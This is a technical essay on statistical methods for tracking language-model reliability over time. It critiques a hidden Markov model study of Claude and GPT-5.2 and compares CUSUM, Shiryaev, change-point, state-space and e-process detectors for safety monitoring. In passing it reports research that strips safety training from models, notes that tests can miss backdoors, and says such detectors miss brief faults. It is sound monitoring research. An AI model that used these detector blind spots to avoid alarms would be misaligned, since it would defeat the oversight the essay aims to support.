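The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on reasoning and coding. The reasoning tasks were yes-or-no questions from the dataset BoolQ, followed by multiple-choice reading questions from RACE-H. The coding tasks were data science problems from DS-1000, followed by short Python problems from MBPP. Each model did all its reasoning tasks in one conversation and all its coding tasks in another, with every earlier question and answer still in its context window. The researchers could check the reasoning answers against a key and run the code on test cases, so they didn't need a judge model.

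The hidden state represents the condition of the conversation, which might worsen if, for example, earlier mistakes mislead the model. A Gibbs sampler fits the hierarchical model, in which each dataset has its own success rate in each state. The researchers compared this model with one that has the same hierarchy but treats all outcomes as independent. The second model comes from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper by much of the same team.

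To choose the number of states, the researchers fitted models with one to four states to the first 70% of each conversation and scored how well each model predicted the last 30%. They settled on three states for Claude's reasoning tasks.

| State | Success rate | Chance of staying for the next task | Average stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 97.8% | 45 tasks |
| 2 | 16.2% | 93.9% | 16 tasks |
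| 3 | 66.0% | 95.2% | 21 tasks |

The fitted model estimated an 89% chance that Claude would succeed at its next reasoning task, with a 95% interval about 22 percentage points wide. The interval from the model that treats tasks as independent was much narrower, and the researchers attribute the difference to dependence between successive tasks.

### A small gain in held-out prediction

A three-state model predicted the held-out reasoning answers only slightly better than a one-state model. Each score below is the logarithm of the probability a fitted model assigned to the whole held-out sequence, so the difference between two scores can be converted into odds.

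| Conversation | One state | Three states | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning | −72.427 | −72.215 | 1.24 to 1 for three states |
| Claude, coding | −21.539 | −23.047 | 4.5 to 1 for one state |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | −70.203 | −70.379 | 1.19 to 1 for one state |
| GPT-5.2, coding | −25.633 | −25.363 | 1.31 to 1 for three states |

For Claude's reasoning tasks, the gain of 0.212 corresponds to a ratio of $e^{0.212} = 1.24$ to 1. This is weaker evidence than a single borderline reading of 12 failures in the invented weekly series, which favours state B by 1.37 to 1, even though the held-out part of the conversation probably contained about 200 questions, judging by the size of the score and a success rate of around 90%. Across all four conversations, the combined scores favour a one-state model over a three-state model by about 3.3 to 1.

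Statisticians who compare models by their predictions would consider a gain of 0.2 too small to interpret. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) found in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* that the usual error estimates become unreliable when two models make similar predictions or when data are scarce. According to *Relationship between elpd differences and likelihood ratios*, a discussion on the forum for the statistical software Stan, their work shows that the usual standard error is often too small when the difference in log score is below 4. A gain of 0.2 is far below that threshold, although the threshold comes from leave-one-out cross-validation and is only a rough guide for a single 70/30 split.

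The case for the third state is weaker still. Moving from two states to three improved the reasoning score by 0.013, which could easily be simulation error from the sampler. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues rejected a fourth state because its gain was small compared with the extra computation, and by the same reasoning they would have rejected the third.

The held-out questions also probably all came from RACE-H, since the BoolQ questions came first and made up nearly half of the total. If so, the comparison does not measure how well the states predict answers to BoolQ questions.

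### Why the interval is wider

A three-state model can produce a wide interval even when the tasks are independent. The researchers showed this by simulating two datasets, one with persistent states and one with independent outcomes, and fitting both models to each.

| Simulated data | Interval width, three-state model | Interval width, independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent states | 0.162 | 0.024 |
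| Independent outcomes | 0.146 | 0.026 |

The three-state interval was almost six times as wide as the other even when the data had no dependence. Adding strong dependence widened it by only about a tenth, so an analyst who saw an interval of about 0.15 couldn't tell whether the data had strong dependence or none.

The extra width comes partly from dividing the same answers among three success rates, so each is estimated from fewer answers. The forecast for the next task also depends on which state the conversation is in at the end, which the model has to infer. If the outcomes are independent, the data don't determine how to divide them among the states. *Overfitting hidden Markov models with an unknown number of states* (van Havre, Rousseau and colleagues, 2016) explains that a model with too many states can fit equally well by leaving the extra states empty or by making them copies of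 real ones. An empty state's success rate comes entirely from the prior. The average success rate may be well determined while the rates for individual states vary widely from one posterior sample to the next.

Shuffling the real answers also gave no clear evidence that dependence caused the wide interval. The researchers changed the order of Claude's reasoning tasks, kept each answer's result, and refitted the three-state model. If dependence had caused the wide interval, a full shuffle should have narrowed it, but the width rose from 0.218 to 0.228. Shuffling whole blocks of tasks, which preserves the order within each block, reduced it to 0.205. These differences are too small to mean much, because the paper reports widths of both 0.218 and 0.203 for what appears to be the same analysis of the unshuffled tasks.

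Dependence reduces the information in a series, just as paraphrases reduce the effective sample size of a suite, so a model that assumes independence can be overconfident. Demonstrating this would require simulating many conversations and counting how often each model's 95% interval contains the true success rate. In the simulation with persistent states, the paper reports an error of 0.0075 for the independent model. It doesn't specify what "error" means, but if it is the distance from the true rate, even that model's narrow interval probably contained the true rate.

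### Do the fitted states match the answers?

The large differences between the three success rates could be due to chance, because a fitting procedure that creates groups will usually find differences between them. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, simulated 100 points with no group structure and used an algorithm to sort them into three clusters. The clusters had clearly different averages, and a standard significance test, which assumes that the groups were chosen in advance, produced far too many false positives. Splitting the data into training and test sets didn't solve the problem, because the algorithm still used the test points to assign them to clusters. Similarly, a hidden Markov model infers its states from the same answers that the analyst then uses to compare the states' success rates.

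The high probabilities of staying in each state would be better evidence, but only if compared with the same probabilities for shuffled tasks. If fitting the model to shuffled tasks also produces long-lasting states, their apparent persistence comes from the fitting procedure.

The fitted switching probabilities are also hard to reconcile with the reliability estimate. In the long run, they imply that a conversation spends about 50% of its time in state 1, 23% in state 2 and 28% in state 3. The average success rate would then be

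$$0.497 \times 95.0\% + 0.226 \times 16.2\% + 0.277 \times 66.0\% \approx 69\%$$

The reported estimate of 89% is a forecast for the next task, so it could be higher if the conversation ended in state 1. But the estimate stayed at 89% after a full shuffle, which suggests that Claude's accuracy over the whole conversation was also close to 89%. The conversation may have been in state 1 nearly all the time, in which case the switching probabilities for the other two states would be estimated from few tasks and depend heavily on the prior. Alternatively, label switching may have blended the states' rates. The number of tasks assigned to each state would help distinguish these explanations.

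If the conversation had moved between such different states, the three-state model should also have predicted much better. Knowing the state would improve the log score by about 0.24 per task on average, or nearly 50 over 200 tasks. The model has to infer the state from earlier answers, so its gain would be smaller, but probably still far more than 0.2. It could have gained almost nothing if the conversation stayed in state 1 throughout the held-out part, but under the fitted probabilities, a stay of 200 tasks has only about a 1% chance.

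### Evidence in favour of the method

The held-out score worked well in the simulations, but the interval width did not. On the data with persistent states, the three-state model scored −716.73 and the independent model −737.65, a difference that corresponds to odds of more than a billion to one. On the independent data, the three-state model scored 0.30 worse, so the extra states gave it no false advantage. The procedure selected one state for two of the four real conversations, Claude's coding and GPT-5.2's reasoning, so it doesn't add states automatically.

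However, the simulated sequences were probably about ten times as long as the real reasoning conversation, judging by their scores, which are about ten times as large. With dependence as strong as in the simulation, a conversation of the real length would have produced a gain of about 2, or odds of roughly 8 to 1. Claude's small gain is therefore evidence against dependence that strong, but the conversation may be too short to reveal weaker dependence.

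The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept, say that three isn't necessarily the true number of states, and warn that the results aren't direct evidence of how context accumulates in real use. Their conversations were made of benchmark questions, whereas real users change the subject and react to earlier answers. The hidden Markov model also assumes that the switching probabilities stay the same throughout a conversation, which would be wrong if a language model became more likely to fail as its context filled up.

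Even clear dependence wouldn't show that the model's memory of the conversation caused it. RACE-H asks several questions about each passage, so neighbouring questions may share a difficult text. To separate the two causes, a researcher could ask the same questions in the same order but start a new conversation for each. If the states still appeared, they would come from the order of the questions rather than the model's memory.

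### Related studies

Other researchers have applied Markov models to language models over short periods. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, fit Markov chains to the steps an AI agent takes within a run. Saravanakumar, Wesenie and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought*, fit a hidden Markov model to a single chain of reasoning, where the hidden state is whether each step is correct.

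In *Temporal Instability Phases Precede and Predict Reasoning Error in Generative Pre-Trained Transformers*, Pendyala looked for persistent states in conversations with the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using a classifier of reasoning quality to sort replies into low, middle and high risk. A failure followed within three turns in 38% of low-risk cases, 68% of middle-risk cases and 89% of high-risk cases. High-risk periods lasted 3.8 turns on average, which Pendyala compares with the 1.5 turns expected if the states were random. But 1.5 is the right comparison only if the three states are equally common. A state that covered 70% of turns would last 3.3 turns on average by chance. Some conversations may also be worse than others from start to finish, which would make the states look persistent.

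Pendyala's comparison within conversations is more convincing. Across 312 periods just before a failure, the measure of instability was higher than it had been earlier in the same conversation. This suggests that some failures have warning signs, but that these appear over a few turns rather than weeks.

Research that tracks endpoints over longer periods has used other methods. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, for example, compares the distribution of an endpoint's answers at different times without inferring hidden states.

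### Applying the design to dated safety readings

A tester could reuse the hierarchical structure and the sampler but would have to change most of the experiment. They should start a new conversation for every prompt, so that one answer can't affect the next. The hidden state would then belong to the endpoint and carry over from one test date to the next. They should also repeat the same prompts on every date, whereas the published study changed datasets partway through each conversation.

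The emission distribution would also have to change. The published model has one right or wrong answer at each time point, so it can't represent a shock shared by 200 answers from the same run. A weekly series needs a distribution for the number of failures in each run, with a term for such shocks. It also needs anchor items and a pinned control model to detect changes in the judge or the testing software. Irregular test dates would require a continuous-time model.

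Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues assume that every state is equally likely at the start. With the fitted success rates, this implies that Claude has only about a 59% chance of answering the first question of a new conversation correctly. The assumption would matter more in a 52-week series than in a conversation of several hundred tasks.

The 70/30 split is the least suitable part of the design. It would leave 16 weeks of a year for testing, and with a 2% weekly chance of a switch, as in the invented series, there is a 72% chance that those weeks contain no switch. The held-out score would then provide little evidence of whether the model can detect one. With 20 similar endpoints, the same 16 weeks would contain about six switches in total. The tester could also fit the model to some endpoints and test it on the others to check whether the estimated rates apply to new endpoints.

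## Choosing between a hidden Markov model and simpler detectors

At a switching rate of 2% a week, one endpoint tested weekly for a year will change state about once, which gives a hidden Markov model very little to learn from. Simpler methods can be more useful for such a series because each is designed for a narrower task.

| What the tester wants to know | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Did behaviour change between two known dates? | Paired comparison on fixed prompts, or a two-sample test of behavioural shift |
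| Has anything changed yet? | CUSUM or Shiryaev's detector |
| When did it change? | Change-point model |
| How far has behaviour moved? | Linear state-space model |
| Which of several conditions is the model in now? | Hidden Markov model |

A hidden Markov model can give some answer to all five questions, but only by assuming more than the other methods do.

### When a paired comparison is enough

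If a provider announces an update and the tester only wants to know whether it changed behaviour on the suite, a paired comparison is enough. The tester runs the same prompts before and after the update, scores both sets of answers with the same judge, and looks at the prompts whose verdicts changed.

Suppose that in the invented series, ten prompts that passed before the update now fail and two that failed now pass, raising the number of failures from 8 to 16. If the update had no effect, each of the 12 changed verdicts would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur 3.9% of the time. This calculation needs no hidden states, switching rates or priors, but it assumes that the prompts vary independently. To allow for shocks that affect a whole run, the tester should run the suite on several days before and after the update.

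Some published comparisons lose the benefit of pairing. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive releases of open-source chat models on fixed sets of 200 items, but calculated its intervals from total counts, as if the two releases had answered different questions. As the paper acknowledges, this can overstate or understate the noise.

The comparison is valid only if the tester chooses the date without looking at the scores. A year of weekly readings has 51 possible dividing points, and a tester who picks the one with the biggest jump will often find a "significant" change in pure noise. When the date is unknown, the method has to account for the search across possible dates.

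### Two-sample tests of behavioural shift

A failure rate can stay the same while the answers change in other ways. For example, a model's average toxicity might not change even though its answers have become either completely clean or very toxic. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that compares whole distributions of scores. The test is an e-process, like the monitor for judges described earlier, but a small neural network sets the bets.

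The tester sends each new prompt to the baseline model and the current one, and a scoring function gives each answer a number between 0 and 1. Call these scores $b_t$ and $b_t'$. The network $\phi$, trained only on earlier answers, converts each score to a number that should differ between the two models. The gambler's wealth then becomes

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,\frac{1+\phi(b_t)-\phi(b_t')}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

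The tester raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The tolerance $\epsilon$ reduces the return on each bet, so that a difference too small to matter does not make the wealth grow.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models to remove their safety training, saved ten checkpoints of each, and tested them for toxic answers. Even for the Llama checkpoints closest to the original, the test detected the change in almost 80% of runs within 2,000 prompts. It needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When both sets of answers came from the same model, it raised an alarm in fewer than 5% of runs.

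They also trained Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks. Toxicity rose, and the test detected all five versions when the tolerance was tight. The most toxic version had been trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences. It was more toxic than a version included for comparison, which another developer had trained to refuse less. An update with an innocent purpose can therefore be worth testing for safety.

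A tester monitoring a commercial endpoint may struggle to supply the baseline. Once the provider replaces a model, outsiders cannot query the old version, so the tester must save a large stock of its answers in advance and use each one only once. At 200 prompts a week, 2,000 prompts would take ten weeks. The test also does not show when the change happened and, as its developers point out, can miss a backdoor that affects only a few unusual prompts. If a suite is scored only as pass or fail, the network can learn only which model fails more often, so a simpler test would be enough.

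### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from industrial quality control for noticing a change soon after it happens. It keeps a running total of the evidence that the endpoint has moved from state A to state B. A reading of $x$ failures contributes the logarithm of its likelihood ratio:

$$\ell(x) = \log\frac{f(x \mid B)}{f(x \mid A)} = 0.736\,x - 8.51$$

A reading of 15 adds about 2.5 and a reading of 8 subtracts about 2.6. The break-even point is between 11 and 12 failures. If the total would fall below zero, the tester sets it to zero:

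$$W_t = \max\bigl(0,\; W_{t-1} + \ell(x_t)\bigr)$$

Without this floor, the total would fall far below zero in a quiet year, and a real change would take many weeks to bring it back up. The tester raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, here 5.

| Week | Failures | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −2.63 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | +2.52 | 2.52 |
| 3 | 8 | −2.63 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | +2.52 | 2.52 |
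| 5 | 15 | +2.52 | 5.05 (alarm) |

The average contribution is −2.6 in state A and +3.3 in state B, so the total stays near zero until the endpoint changes and then climbs. According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a threshold of $b$ limits false alarms to about one in $e^b$ readings, or one in 148 weeks here. For binomial readings with these rates, false alarms are rarer than that limit, at about one in 800 weeks on average. After a real change to state B, the alarm comes at the second or third reading, 2.3 on average. A fixed threshold of 18 failures has a similar false alarm rate but takes three readings on average, because it ignores earlier weeks.

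Raising the threshold by 1 delays detection by about a third of a week and makes false alarms nearly three times rarer. The right setting depends on what the alarm triggers, because a tester can accept many more false alarms if each one leads to an extra test run than if each one takes a product offline. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for monitoring deployed models in this way and lists possible responses to an alarm, from recalibration to human review to suspending a feature.

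CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any detector with the same average time between false alarms, but this result assumes independent readings and known failure rates. If the rate rose from 4% to only 5.5%, the average reading of 11 would still subtract 0.4 from the score, so an alarm would depend on unusually high readings and take about 15 weeks on average. A tester who ignored shared shocks would get far more false alarms than planned. If the shocks reduced the effective sample size to 80, a reading of 15 should add only about 1.0, and it would take five such readings in a row to reach the threshold.

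Thresholds also transfer badly between models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) set CUSUM thresholds on GPT-4o-mini to detect worsening answers within long dialogues. One of these rules, applied unchanged to other models, detected the change in 6 of 18 dialogues on Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 on Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule on a different measure detected 11 on Llama and 16 on Gemma, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues without a change. A tester should therefore set the threshold from null tests on a model with a similar failure rate and noise.

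Detectors of this kind can also miss brief faults. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) shows that they need a persistent deviation and fail on classifiers that correct themselves soon after a change. The effect is the same if a provider fixes a fault within days. One week with 16 failures adds 3.3 to the detector's running total, and an ordinary week then cancels most of it.

### Shiryaev's detector

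CUSUM treats the date of the change as an unknown number with no prior probability. In the 1960s Albert Shiryaev solved the Bayesian version of the problem, in which a change has the same probability $\rho$ of arriving at each step. The solution is a hidden Markov model with two states and no way back:

$$\Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 1-\rho & \rho \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

To see this, take the forward recursion. If the probability of state B was $\phi$ last week, the predicted probability this week is $\phi + (1-\phi)\rho$ for state B and $(1-\phi)(1-\rho)$ for state A. Dividing one by the other, and writing $O = \phi/(1-\phi)$ for the odds, gives predicted odds of $(O+\rho)/(1-\rho)$. The new reading multiplies them by its likelihood ratio $\Lambda_t$:

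$$O_t = \frac{O_{t-1}+\rho}{1-\rho}\,\Lambda_t$$

Setting $R_t = O_t/\rho$ turns this into

$$R_t = (1+R_{t-1})\,\frac{\Lambda_t}{1-\rho}$$

which is Shiryaev's statistic as given by Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*. The tester raises an alarm when the probability of state B passes a threshold. For a given overall probability of a false alarm, no other rule has a shorter average delay, provided the failure rates and $\rho$ are correct. As $\rho$ approaches zero, the formula becomes the Shiryaev–Roberts detector, which a tester can use without an estimate of the switching rate.

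With $\rho$ at 2%, the probability of a change after each of the five readings in the table is 0.001, 0.21, 0.02, 0.35 and 0.88. If the tester raises an alarm only once this probability passes 0.95, at most 5% of alarms will be false, as long as the hidden Markov model is right. The CUSUM threshold instead limits how often false alarms occur on an endpoint that never changes.

The equivalence also holds when there are several states before the change and several after it. In *Exactly Optimal Bayesian Quickest Change Detection for Hidden Markov Models*, Ford, James and Molloy (2020) let the process move within each group of states but not return from the later group to the earlier one. They prove that the best rule is still a threshold on the total probability of the later group. This matches the structure suggested earlier for a model with normal and faulty states in each trained version,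 so the tester could detect a new version without raising an alarm for every ordinary fault.

Allowing a return to state A makes almost no difference before the first alarm. With a 2% weekly chance of recovery, the probability of state B after the fifth reading is 0.87 instead of 0.88. The difference appears when the endpoint recovers. Suppose it produces 16 failures a week for ten weeks and then 8 a week. The model that allows a return puts the probability of state B below one half after two readings of 8. The no-return model takes twelve, and it then assigns more than half the probability to the endpoint never having left state A. In practice, a tester would restart the detector after the alarm and swap the two states to watch for recovery.

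### Change-point models

CUSUM gives a rough date for a change, the week after the total was last at zero, which is week 4 in the table. A change-point model gives every possible date a probability. If there was exactly one change from state A to state B during the five weeks, and each date was equally likely beforehand, week 4 is only slightly more likely than week 2, at 49% compared with 44%.

*Hidden Markov Model Applications in Change-Point Analysis* (Luong, Perduca and Nuel, 2012) shows how to calculate such probabilities with the forward and backward passes of a hidden Markov model. In its version of the no-return model, the analyst fixes the number of segments, and the assumed switching probability then has no effect on the dates of the changes. This is useful when a drift series is so short that the analyst can hardly estimate that probability from it, but the analyst has to decide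 how many changes there were. *Fast estimation of posterior probabilities in change-point models* (2012) notes that this model needs fewer assumptions, but that letting old states return is preferable in many practical situations.

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, developed a version of changepoint detection that updates with each new reading. Its hidden quantity is the run length, the number of readings since the last change. Each week the run length either grows by one or drops to zero, and a drop means that a new failure rate is drawn from the prior, unrelated to the old one. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) describes the calculation as essentially the same as that for hidden Markov models.

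This method suits a tester who doesn't know what a bad state would look like, but it needs more evidence to detect one. A reading of 16 is 26 times as probable under state B's known rate of 8% as under state A's 4%. If the new rate could be anything from 0% to 20%, that ratio falls to about 6. The method also starts afresh after every change, so it has to estimate the 4% rate again when an endpoint returns to it.

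### Gradual drift and continual learning

When behaviour changes a little every week, a linear state-space model is the natural choice. Its hidden state is a number, $\theta_t$, that follows a random walk:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_t, \qquad X_t = \theta_t + e_t$$

The variance $q$ of $\eta_t$ sets the speed of drift, and the variance of $e_t$ is the evaluation noise. The usual way to estimate $\theta_t$ is the Kalman filter, which moves the current estimate part of the way towards each new reading. If the expected count drifts by about half a failure a week ($q = 0.25$) and the noise has a variance of 8, each reading moves the estimate 16% of the way, so a reading of 15 raises an estimate of 8 to 9.1.

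For the same reason, the model responds slowly to a sudden jump. If the expected count went from 8 to 16 overnight, the estimate would take four weeks to get halfway there and about three months to get 90% of the way.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, used this kind of model on an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches between March and August 2026. The raw trend flattened when a reviewer joined who was 0.79 standard deviations stricter than another. The two had scored some of the same batches, so Zhang and Esposito could correct for the difference, and they found that the agent's reliability had risen by 0.53 standard deviations. Over the same period, support tickets about interviews fell relative to tickets about technical issues, which supports the finding that reliability rose but not the estimate of how much.

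A state-space model also shows how long a test result stays useful. If the uncertainty just after a test is $P_0$, it grows to $P_0 + qs$ after $s$ weeks and reaches the square of an important change $D$ when

$$s = \frac{D^2 - P_0}{q}$$

Zhang and Esposito used the largest difference they saw across a software release for $D$, which gave a horizon of about five weeks. They warn that the figure is imprecise and reflects a few step-like changes. A random walk spreads those steps evenly over time, so it probably overstates the drift in quiet weeks and understates how fast the agent can change. A model with discrete states might fit the same data better.

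Discrete states would be the worse choice for a continually learning model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes systems whose weights update as people use them. In one of its scenarios, the model gradually learns to refuse less because users who push back against refusals are usually legitimate. Such a system produces a spectrum of versions with no natural boundaries between them. According to the article, continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models as of January 2026.

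Suppose such a model's failure rate rose steadily from 4% to 8% over a year. A two-state hidden Markov model would tend to estimate rates of about 5% and 7%, with a switch in the middle of the year, and the tester would look for a midsummer cause that didn't exist. Adding states would approximate the rise as a series of steps, but each step's failure rate would have to be estimated from a few weeks of data, and the endpoint would never return to an earlier step. CUSUM would also be slow to detect the rise, since its total would not start to climb on average until the rate passed 5.8%, in about week 23.

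### The case for and against a hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model is most useful when old conditions return, because it can learn about one state from several episodes. Both a hidden Markov model and CUSUM can combine evidence from several suites, but with CUSUM the tester has to specify in advance one pattern of change to look for.

A hidden Markov model also handles missing dates easily, because the chance of an unseen switch keeps growing through the gap, whereas a CUSUM total stays the same. Finally, smoothing gives the probability of each state for every past week, which helps a tester decide whether a complaint from March coincided with a bad state.

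The main argument against using a hidden Markov model is that most series contain too few switches between states to estimate the transition matrix and emission distribution it needs. Even with ten switches, the typical error in the estimated switching rate is about a third of the true value.

Pambukyan and Nersisyan (2026), in *Sliding-Window Detection of Hidden Regimes Under Stochastic Switching*, calculated how much less accurate a moving average is than a hidden Markov filter. When switches are very rare and the noise is normally distributed, the best moving average misidentifies the system's state twice as often as the filter. An average that gives more weight to recent readings does so at most 1.39 times as often. For the invented series, their formula suggests averaging about four weeks, which would give the wrong state in roughly 4% of weeks, compared with 11% for single readings.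 A moving average therefore provides most of the filter's improvement over single readings, and it needs only the two average counts and a rough switching rate. Poor estimates of the filter's rates could erase its remaining advantage.

### A decision rule

The cut-offs below are rules of thumb.

1. **If the date of the possible change is known,** use a paired comparison on fixed prompts. Two runs are the minimum, and several on each side are better.
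2. **If the date is unknown and the tester has a year or less of weekly readings from one endpoint,** use CUSUM for live alarms and a change-point model to date the change afterwards. If the bad state's failure rate is unknown, use the method of Adams and MacKay.
3. **If behaviour probably changes gradually,** use a linear state-space model.
4. **If old states recur,** use a hidden Markov model, provided the data contain at least ten switches, probably from several endpoints, or the tester can fix the main rates from earlier experiments. With less information than that, use CUSUM in both directions.
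5. **If someone needs a guarantee about false alarms,** let CUSUM or an e-process trigger the formal alarm. CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur, so one will come eventually. An e-process limits the chance of ever having one, usually at the cost of slower detection. A hidden Markov model can run alongside to help interpret the alarm, but its probabilities carry no such guarantee when the priors or the noise model are wrong.
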